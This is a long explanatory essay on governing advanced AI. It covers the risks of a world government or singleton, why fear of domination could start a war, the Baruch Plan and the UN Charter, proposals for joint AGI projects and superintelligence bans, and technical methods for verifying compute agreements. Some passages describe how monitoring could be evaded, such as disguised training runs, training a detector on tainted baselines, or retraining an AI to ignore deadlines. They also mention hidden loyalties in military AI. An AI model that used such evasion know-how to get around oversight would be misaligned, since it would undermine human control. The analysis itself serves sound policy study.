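Other countries usually limit the damage that one bad government can do. They may overtake it economically, invade it or take in its refugees. Their inventions may spread to it, and their success may inspire its people to demand reform. A singleton has no neighbours to do any of these things. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly objects that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country.

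These limits can fail under anarchy too. The outside world did not stop Stalin or Mao, and many of their victims could not leave. But because other societies survived, reformers in both countries had models to copy and partners to trade with. A singleton's subjects would have no other society to trade with or learn from, and could draw only on history and their own imagination.

Bostrom also points out that some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, which would be a drawback even if the government were benevolent. Whether the benefits of coordination would outweigh this drawback depends on how the singleton works and how serious the problems are that only it can solve. Creating one could also be dangerous, especially if a state or group tried to impose it by force on others with significant power. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton could be burdensome and risky as well.

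Caplan described "one particularly scary scenario" in which people who exaggerate threats to humanity persuade countries to unite, and the union becomes totalitarian. Unification could be dangerous even if the threats are not exaggerated. Fear could concentrate control of AI in a similar way. A government might centralise AI development to prevent an accident or to keep AI from terrorists, and so give a few officials the exclusive access that a coup requires.

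### Why fear of domination could start a war

Countries would act before they knew whether domination was permanent. MacAskill and Hadshar warn in their Forethought note that the prospect of a world government makes countries outside the leading project more likely to take drastic action, such as stealing the model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI), skipping safety measures to catch up, or launching a military strike.

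The leader could promise not to abuse its power, and might mean it. But other countries would know that it could break the promise once it was strong enough. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have a reason to break it.

Whether a rival attacks also depends on how long it expects domination to last. Suppose a rival values its independence at 100, and a war would do it 20 worth of damage and have a 50% chance of keeping it independent. If it expects domination to be permanent and values that outcome at 0, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. Waiting is worth more if the chance that the leader will dominate it is below 70%.

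Now suppose the rival expects domination to be mild or brief and values that outcome at 60. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 60. Waiting is worth at least 60 even if domination is certain, so the rival never gains by attacking.

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds more generally. The more firmly governments believe that the first country to build AGI will rule forever, the more willing they will be to fight early. The leading country may expect an attack and rush to make itself invulnerable. A war could therefore begin over domination that would have collapsed in a few decades.

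### Safeguards and how they fail

Most safeguards would have to be in place before anyone dominates, since a ruler without rivals could refuse to accept them later. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the related point that people cannot always leave the problems created by advanced AI for future AI systems to solve. For example, a new dictator's AI would advise the dictator.

**Time-limited powers.** MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that if several governments build AGI together, they should agree in advance to renegotiate how they govern the project after a fixed number of years. Their model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began in 1964 under interim agreements that a permanent treaty later replaced. This way, nobody would have to design a good world government in a hurry. The governments would have longer to think before negotiating a permanent arrangement, and could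 use advanced AI to help.

Whoever controls the AI project under a temporary agreement may be far stronger when it expires than when they signed it. Roman law limited dictators to six months, but by 44 BC Julius Caesar had enough power to become dictator for life. By contrast, the leading member of Intelsat, the satellite consortium, did not gain the ability to conquer the others while its interim agreements were in force. A deadline is safer if the holder's power lapses automatically unless several parties renew it, for instance because the AI stops taking orders. This safeguard fails if the holder can retrain the AI to ignore the date.

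Control should be split so that no single person can use the most powerful AI or command enough automated forces to take over. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that several people approve major orders to automated forces, or that orders pass through human officers who each control only a few machines. They also want armies to buy from several developers whose systems come from different AI projects, so that one hidden loyalty cannot spread through the whole force. Automated weapons should have an off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

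If any three of five people must approve access to a model's weights, and a plotter has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of them, the plotter succeeds about 0.9% of the time. But if one president appoints all five and can dismiss them, the plotter may need to corrupt only the president, in which case requiring three approvals adds almost no protection. Requiring more approvals also makes it easier for a few people to block a legitimate order in an emergency. An off-switch has a similar weakness, because an enemy who seized it could disarm the country.

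A multilateral project would split control between governments, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. MacAskill and Hadshar propose giving each country a fixed number of votes that reflects its size. One vote per person would be dangerous if AI allowed a country to create millions of digital citizens, or to grow children in artificial wombs and have robots raise them, because whichever population grew fastest could take over. One vote per country would give small countries far more power per person than large ones. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed votes could become very unfair if populations later changed a lot.

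Powerful leaders can remove many of these protections. Davidson and his co-authors accept this but still expect them to help, because some, such as technically enforced contract terms, can't be changed without another party's consent. Protections could also help because many leaders might seize power only if it were easy. This argument is plausible for a president who would have to fight courts, companies and the legislature at once. It is weaker in a war, when all three might agree to suspend the protections.

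MacAskill and Hadshar recommend that the leading project share its benefits with other countries and assure them that it will respect their sovereignty. Countries that received the benefits and trusted the assurance would have less reason to attack. The promise of benefits is easier to make credible because countries can see whether they arrive, whereas the promise about sovereignty matters most after the leader has become strong enough to break it.

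Ukraine's experience shows how weak such promises can be. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Outsiders would be safer with something the leader could not easily take back, such as their own nuclear forces, control of parts the leader needs to make chips, or copies of its AI. But the leader would be reluctant to allow these, partly because outsiders could use them for blackmail. MacAskill and Hadshar also want to give authoritarian countries little formal power over the project. China and Russia might therefore receive the weakest assurances, although they are among the countries most able to attack.

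**Protected internal diversity.** Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within it. Regions could try different laws and economic systems, and if people could move between regions, they could again choose which system to live under. People could also see when a policy failed in another region, as they can with other countries today.

The central authority would have to tolerate this, and a new ruler could stop doing so. Regions would be better protected if they kept some armed forces or AI systems of their own, but regions strong enough to resist a bad central government might also be strong enough to break away from a good one.

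## Founding a common authority by consent

If states created a common authority by agreement, they could write safeguards into its treaty before anyone dominated. The difficulty is founding it. On Kavka's reading, Hobbes's argument for the state leaves this problem unsolved. Obeying a common power is rational once it exists, because it punishes those who disobey, but nobody can safely be the first to lay down arms to create it.

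Suppose two rivals could each hand their most dangerous weapons to a common authority. With invented values, each gets 4 if both comply and 2 if neither does. If only one complies, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, complying is worth 4*p* on average and holding out is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so a country should comply only if *p* is above two thirds. If both put the chance at 60%, neither complies, although both want the authority to exist.

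Now suppose the country that holds out could use its weapons to dominate the other, and values that at 5. Holding out is then worth more than complying for every value of *p*, so even complete trust doesn't help. A decisive lead in AI could offer this kind of advantage.

Treaties solve part of the problem by binding nobody until enough countries have joined. The American constitution took effect only after nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, and the UN Charter only after all five permanent members of the Security Council and most other signatories had done so. No country is then legally bound alone, but one still has to be the first to give up its weapons or open its laboratories. Negotiators can divide the handover into small steps, but then they have to agree on the order.

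### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to put atomic weapons under international control failed largely over that order. In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists working under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous atomic work. They doubted that inspectors could reliably tell peaceful work from military work in national plants. Under their plan, any country caught doing dangerous work would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose, because only the agency was allowed to do it.

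President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. In the version he announced on 14 June 1946, countries that broke the rules would face sure punishment, and no permanent member could use its Security Council veto to protect itself. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

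Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss controls, and the veto would stay.

Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly in return for a promise it could not check.

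The dispute over the veto was bitter, but it may have mattered less than the dispute over the order of steps. Baruch thought a treaty without certain punishment would be worthless. Acheson thought removing the veto would achieve nothing, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to choose between war and doing nothing, whatever the voting rules were. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council.

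A better offer might not have worked either. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he had little reason to stop it for a plan that left the United States ahead. The Americans also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

### What the great powers kept in the UN Charter

Negotiators succeeded with the UN Charter by asking much less of the strongest countries. American planners had at first been more ambitious. According to the Global Governance Forum's *A Brief History of Global Governance*, President Roosevelt set up a committee on the post-war order in early 1942, and until October 1943 much of the discussion was about a body based on federal principles, like the United States.

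In 1944 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China designed the United Nations as an association of states, not a federation. At Yalta in February 1945 Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that a permanent member could veto any action by the Security Council but could not stop it from discussing a dispute. When fifty countries met in San Francisco that spring, the smaller ones attacked the veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy, and the smaller countries gave way.

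The five permanent members of the UN Security Council kept their armies and could veto enforcement, the choice of Secretary-General and changes to the Charter. UN members were also supposed to sign agreements making some of their forces available to the Council, but none ever did. In a research note they call tentative, van der Merwe and Hadshar judge that the veto was probably close to inevitable. The American Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

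Those concessions are now hard to undo. The Global Governance Forum's *Reinventing the United Nations* accepts that some states can block fundamental reform, but argues that people who call reform unattainable underestimate the flexibility built into the Charter. The Charter may be flexible enough to allow new agencies and working methods, but it is much harder to believe that it could allow the veto to be removed, since each of the five permanent members would have to vote to give it up.

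### Russell's case for force

In his 1950 essay, Bertrand Russell concluded that humanity lacked the statesmanship to found a world government by consent alone, and that force would be needed to establish it and hold it together in its early years. He wanted the English-speaking countries to offer others an alliance that pooled their armed forces, with economic and military inducements for hesitant countries. Once the alliance was strong enough, it would threaten any great power that still refused to join, and treat it as an enemy if it persisted. Russell hoped the alliance would be so strong that it would not have to fight.

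Russell was right that the great powers would not consent, but his alternative depended on the last holdout being weak enough to give in, and the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb by the time the essay appeared. If the threat failed, the alliance would have to either back down or start the war that a world government was meant to prevent.

His plan is still a useful comparison for proposals about AI, most of which also begin with a willing group, offer benefits to those who join and make life harder for those who don't. The proposals differ mainly in how far they would go against a great power that refuses to join.

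### An international project to build AGI

The most detailed proposal for a joint AGI project is modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States shared a system it could have built alone because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries and because the satellites needed ground stations on foreign soil. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated the best terms they could get.

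Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, which was impossible without some European support. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

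Forethought accepts that the stakes and the military uses are greater for AGI than for satellites, but points out that the United States depends more on its allies this time. For example, the United States cannot make the most advanced chips without machines from the Netherlands.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would fund one project much larger than any rival, hire companies to do the work, and ban other large training runs unless the project approved them. To make Chinese membership more likely, Taiwan would not be a founder, but it could join later. The arrangement would be temporary, with a new agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever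 came first.

Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership. The United States would own 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that respect the rules 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no vote. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

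If the two-thirds rule counts all the shares, the United States needs almost all the other founders' votes to pass a major decision. But nobody would have bought the 23% on the first day. If only the founders' votes count, the United States has 52 out of 67, or 78%, and could pass major decisions alone. The second condition, that six of the nine founders agree, would then be the only real check on the United States, and the draft treaty text leaves it out.

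China would get much less protection. Even if it bought the entire 23%, it could not block a two-thirds vote by itself, whereas the United States could block anything. If China stayed out but stopped training the most advanced models, it would receive a share of the profits, limited access to the AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it kept training them, members would cut it off from all AI-related trade. This is a reasonable offer to a country that expects to lose the race, but China may not expect to lose.

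Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends giving other countries a limited role in an international AGI project. It argues that most of the benefit of including them comes from giving them real influence over a few decisions, and that a weaker American position would make the project less feasible and more bureaucratic. Forethought does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

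### A convention at the last moment

MacAskill suggests postponing most of the bargaining until an intelligence explosion begins. In his Forethought note on a global convention, a panel of experts would announce when one was beginning, guided by agreed technical and economic indicators. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month after the announcement and to host negotiations on everything from new weapons to the ownership of resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions.

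If the panel acts too early, governments won't believe the matter is urgent, but if it acts too late, one country may already be so far ahead that the others have nothing to bargain with. MacAskill thinks a takeoff lasting months or a few years would leave enough time in between, but concedes that one lasting days or weeks would not.

He also argues that a country in the lead would have reason to pause, because a pause would reduce the risk of theft, attack or a cut in chip supplies, and because its leaders might fear what an intelligence explosion would do to their own position. A one-month pause would use up little of a long lead but much of a short one. A reader of the note objected that governments might put off dealing with the gradual dangers of AI while waiting for an explosion that never came.

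### Banning superintelligence

Other writers want governments to agree not to build the most dangerous systems. *Taking control* (Miotti 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training any AI with more than a set amount of computing power, and a multinational consortium to bring advanced AI under democratic oversight.

The most complete draft of a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if built with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than some 2025 models needed, and require approval for runs above 10²². The treaty, which could last for decades, would also restrict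 research into better training methods, since these would make a fixed limit less and less effective.

The United States and China would lead as the first members of an executive council that could later admit others. In the full draft treaty, the council decides by consensus, so each member has a veto. This is closer to the UN Charter than to the Baruch Plan. But the veto would not protect a country that broke the rules, because the draft lets any member act against a forbidden project without waiting for the council. Other countries would get security and access to AI for permitted uses if they joined, and could face sanctions if they did not.

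This plan depends on what leaders believe about the danger. In the earlier example, a country that valued domination at 5 would never comply. If it believed that winning the race would kill its own people too, holding out would be worth 0, and it should comply whenever the chance of its rival complying was above one third. Fear of the technology can therefore lead a country to comply despite considerable distrust. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and that their treaty would give up the American lead, which they estimate at about six months over the nearest Chinese company. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

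### Shares and off-switches

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests an alternative that does not require founding a common authority. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments worldwide would be encouraged to buy shares, and the host government would promise not to seize the companies. He describes this as close to the status quo. Rivals would have a peaceful way to gain from the first AGI and some say in how its developer used it.

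Bostrom defends the fairness of the idea by comparing it with a project run by the American government, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. On a common measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, he puts such a project at 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and votes could be more unequal still. He imagines shares with one, ten or a thousand votes each. If 90% of shares had one vote, 9% had ten and 1% had a thousand, that last 1% would carry about 85% of the votes.

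Bostrom thinks shares might make a rival power's own project less urgent, and could tip it towards abandoning the project if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous. He doesn't claim they would persuade it to do so today. But the host government would still regulate the company, and if it broke its promises, shareholders in Beijing could only sue, vote or sell. In an emergency they might be able to seize data centres on their own territory.

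Another proposal from 2026 would have an international body gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few sites and develop AI there. To give members power over the project, a minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips at any time, and the sites would be far from cities so that a state with missiles could destroy them as a last resort. European countries would begin by forming a coalition and warning that they might act against anybody who developed AGI outside such an arrangement. The threatened measures would start with trade and could escalate to strikes. The proposal's author is unsure whether this approach would do more good than harm. Like Russell's plan, it relies on threats against great powers, and a government that does not believe the threats might go ahead anyway.

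| Proposal | Who belongs | Who decides | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then anyone who buys in | The United States on most matters; two thirds on major ones | Benefits if they stop advanced training, exclusion from AI trade if they don't |
| Global convention | The United States and countries that pause | Probably the United States | No seat at the talks |
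| Ban on superintelligence | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | A council whose members each have a veto | Export controls and sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders, under the host country's laws | They can buy shares later or build their own AI |
| Shared off-switches | Willing states, perhaps Europeans first | An international body, though a minority of states can halt work | Warnings, trade measures and possibly strikes |

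None of these would create a world state. The ban and the shared off-switches come closest to a common authority, because they are meant to bind even the strongest countries on one matter. Open global investment would leave international anarchy in place.

The table also shows that when a few members can block a decision, joining is safer but acting is harder. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* surveys the rules that such bodies use and finds all of them unsatisfactory. It attributes this more to the difficulty of designing a rule that is efficient and protects members' legitimate interests than to the great powers. It suggests quadratic voting, in which members can buy extra votes on questions they care about, but the price rises with the square of the number of votes, so three votes cost nine times as much as one. This would let a country defend a vital interest without giving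 it a veto over everything, but it would do little to reassure a government that thought losing a vote could end its independence.

### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither government had committed to limits on AI development, and Trump said that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

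Four days after the announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It is voluntary and binds no foreign country. Three years earlier, Miotti had argued that voluntary commitments by AI companies would be an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction.

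The heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The General Assembly had already decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern it. The panel's job is to summarise evidence, and it has no power to give orders. Bostrom cites earlier UN plans of this kind as a sign that multilateral efforts are far from being able to govern AGI.

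These steps resemble the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, in which the two powers share information before they accept limits. But governments also open hotlines when they intend to keep competing. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and built most of their nuclear weapons afterwards.

### When consent has worked

States have agreed to strong common rules when cheating by one state could not ruin the others. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has ratified it. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. If one government had cheated, the ozone layer would have suffered a little more damage, but the other members would not have been defeated in a war.

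States have needed an outside protector to pool power over matters closer to security. France proposed a common authority over coal and steel in May 1950, and six European countries had it running by the summer of 1952, seven years after the war. It could issue binding decisions to firms in both France and West Germany. But American troops were stationed in Europe and West Germany was not yet fully sovereign, so France was much less exposed than it would have been alone. The United States and China have no such protector.

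The strongest participant has also had to gain something it could not get alone. The United States needed foreign ground stations for Intelsat and wanted the wartime allies inside the United Nations. In each case it kept enough votes to protect itself. Any AI agreement would need the consent of at least two such powers, and each would want the same protection.

A forecaster should therefore first ask which party must take a risk before the others. The Baruch Plan did not settle this in a way that satisfied both sides. An AI proposal has the same weakness if it requires China to stop training while the United States keeps the best models, or requires the United States to pause before anyone can check that China has paused. A proposal is also less likely to succeed if a country whose consent is essential cannot block decisions that threaten it, or if the plan depends on leaders sharing a fear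 they have not yet expressed.

The US–China dialogue would become more than a hotline if officials began exchanging lists of their largest data centres or discussing which side would halt which training runs and when. Baruch and Gromyko could not agree on the equivalent questions about atomic weapons.

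## Verifying agreements without a central authority

In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko asked the United States to give up its atomic monopoly in return for a promise it could not verify. If governments could reliably check that others were keeping an AI agreement, they could accept limits without any authority above them. Each would keep its own forces and its right to withdraw, and would stay in the agreement because it could see the others complying.

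Verification could make complying the better choice for the two rivals from the last section even when they trust each other less. Without any checks, each should comply only if it put the chance of the other complying above two thirds. Suppose, with the same payoffs, that each side has a probability *q* of catching a cheat in time to stop complying too, so that both get 2. Complying is then the better choice if the chance of the rival complying is above 2(1 − *q*)/(3 − *q*), which is 40% if *q* is 50% and about 10% if *q* is 90%. In the harder version, where a successful cheat could dominate the other side and valued that at 5, complying was never the better choice, however likely the rival was to comply. With verification, it can be once *q* is above one third.

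Catching a cheat "in time" means within the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to become too strong to punish after breaking a rule. If breakout takes three months and inspectors need six months to find the project, *q* is zero.

Better ways of checking missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They judge that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because the devices move around and armies keep them secret.

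### Choosing a limit and declaring what it covers

An agreement could limit chips, training runs, deployments or research. Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects made in very few factories. A training run leaves little trace outside the building, but a large one occupies thousands of chips for months. Checking a rule on deployment, such as a duty to test models before release, requires proof that the model in use is the one that passed the test.

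Research is the hardest to check because much of it needs little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, powerful AI chips that Nvidia launched in 2022. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers at the frontier also need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

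For training runs, governments would have to agree on a number of calculations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the limits in several proposals. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations, another proposal sets the line at 10²⁵, and two others set it at 10²⁷. The choice determines how small a hidden site inspectors have to find. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second at full speed, which gives these times:

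| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

Real training runs take longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Each government would then declare its chips, where they are and what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), splits the checking into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A declaration helps with the last task even if it is false, because any undeclared site then breaks the agreement, whatever it is computing. The Americans who drafted the first version of the Baruch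 Plan reasoned the same way about undeclared atomic work.

### Counting chips and visiting sites

Inspectors could start by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately if they let the inspectors in (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI, 2024).

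Servers in known places could also verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake its location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think that within about a year governments could introduce checks on where chips are, who uses them and what for. They wrote about American export controls but expect the same methods to help with international agreements.

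Inspectors inside a company could learn far more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* points out that AI companies already keep logs of their experiments and computing jobs, so they could give inspectors permission to read them. There is a precedent in the United States, where the nuclear regulator has had full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the same government that the plants answer to. A Chinese inspector who read an American company's logs could learn how to copy its methods, and a Chinese company would have the same fear about an American inspector. Many of the technical proposals are meant to avoid this problem.

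### Checking the work without seeing it

The basic tool is a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A company running a data centre could send inspectors a hash of every record as the work proceeds. Later the inspectors would pick some records at random, and the company would have to send the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Software there would check that each original matched its hash and that the recorded work followed the rules, and the inspectors would see only the result.

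Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. The chance is the same however many records there are, so a small neutral data centre could check a very large one.

To verify a declared training run, the neutral data centre would rerun randomly chosen parts of it and compare the results. Inspectors would then add up the computing time used by the confirmed work and check whether enough is left over for a secret run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and the checks account for 95% of a month's computing time. The other 5% is 360,000 chip-hours, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ calculations at full speed. That is enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ but less than a seven-hundredth of a limit of 10²⁷.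 Verifying work by rerunning it is also difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results when repeated, and a cheat might design false records to pass partial checks.

The inspectors must also be sure that the hashes cover everything the chips did. One option is confidential computing, a feature of some leading chips that keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it and produces a signed statement of which program ran. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could show that a training run met agreed limits without revealing its exact size. But nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, so each government would worry that the other's spies had tampered with the design. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control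 talks between the United States and Russia never produced agreement on a chip that both could trust.

Cankaya and colleagues would avoid the need for such a chip by putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world to hash all the traffic. Optical splitters would copy the light in the fibre, so the company could confirm for itself that the inspectors received only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device but expect a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would detect the results of secret work leaving through the cables, but not the work itself, so inspectors would still have to watch the building. Harack and colleagues also prefer equipment outside the chip, because new features inside it would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

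Electricity use offers an independent check. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its activity. He fitted a detector only to permitted work (idling and answering users' requests) so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

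Two earlier studies from 2026 that Kimpson describes fitted their detectors to examples of training instead. The detectors were 97% and 98% accurate, but detection fell as low as 43% against a disguise missing from the examples. Kimpson's method has a different weakness because it relies on a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it. Inspectors can test the detector by running known training, but this does not expose every such failure.

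Kimpson tested one chip running one small model, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat his detector. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would need to combine the signals from many chips before investigating. The true rate is uncertain because the test produced only one false alarm.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

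Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest they can detect is about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. In the one test they rely on, an automatic classifier found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 chips needs the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these.

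Using sales records, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement. Such tracking is feasible today because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced chips.

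Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ operations on AI training takes a site that satellites would probably spot unless its owner went to great lengths to conceal it, but a hundred chips could be enough to break a limit of 10²⁴. Verifying the strictest treaty therefore depends more on chip records and people than on satellites.

Whistleblowing is one of the few verification methods that work on a site of any size. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests that governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. If each of 100 people on a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it each year, the chance of at least one report in a year would be about 87%, compared with 18% for a project of ten people. As AI takes over more research, secret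 projects will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will become less effective.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | How many chips are where | Ready, if governments grant access |
| Chips that prove their location | Rough location | Simple versions possible within about a year |
| Inspectors inside companies | Almost everything, including trade secrets | Ready, if governments grant access |
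| Confidential computing | Which program ran | On some leading chips, but perhaps not secure against a determined state |
| Network devices | Hashes of incoming and outgoing data | Designed, not built |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether the records are true | Needs a neutral data centre and more research |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip is doing undeclared work | Laboratory tests |
| Satellites | That a large site exists | In use |
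| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever the staff know | Ready, with uncertain results |

### When inspections add up

If each inspection has a 10% chance of finding a violation, 22 independent inspections have about a 90% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.9²²). Even poor inspections can therefore deter cheating if there are enough of them and each has an independent chance of success.

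Repeated inspections are often not independent, because they can share a blind spot. Suppose that 30% of violations are of a kind the inspectors' method cannot detect, and each inspection catches the others 14.3% of the time. A single inspection still has a 10% chance of finding a violation, but 22 inspections find it only 68% of the time, compared with 90% if they were independent, and no number of inspections can raise that above 70%. A clean record is also less reassuring. A government that initially saw a 20% chance of its rival cheating should lower this to 2.4% after 22 clean independent inspections, but only to 7.5% if the inspections share this blind spot.

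Satellites and electricity records both struggle to detect sites below 10 megawatts. If each method found 80% of hidden sites independently, together they would miss 4%, but if they missed the same sites, they would miss 20%. It would be better to add a method that fails for unrelated reasons, such as informants, who can report a site that has no cooling towers, or a chip register, which does not depend on anyone's willingness to come forward.

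Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance alone. They consider the layers "largely independent", but a government that controls a site's guards, staff and power supply could both interfere with the sensors and intimidate the whistleblowers. The layers also cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

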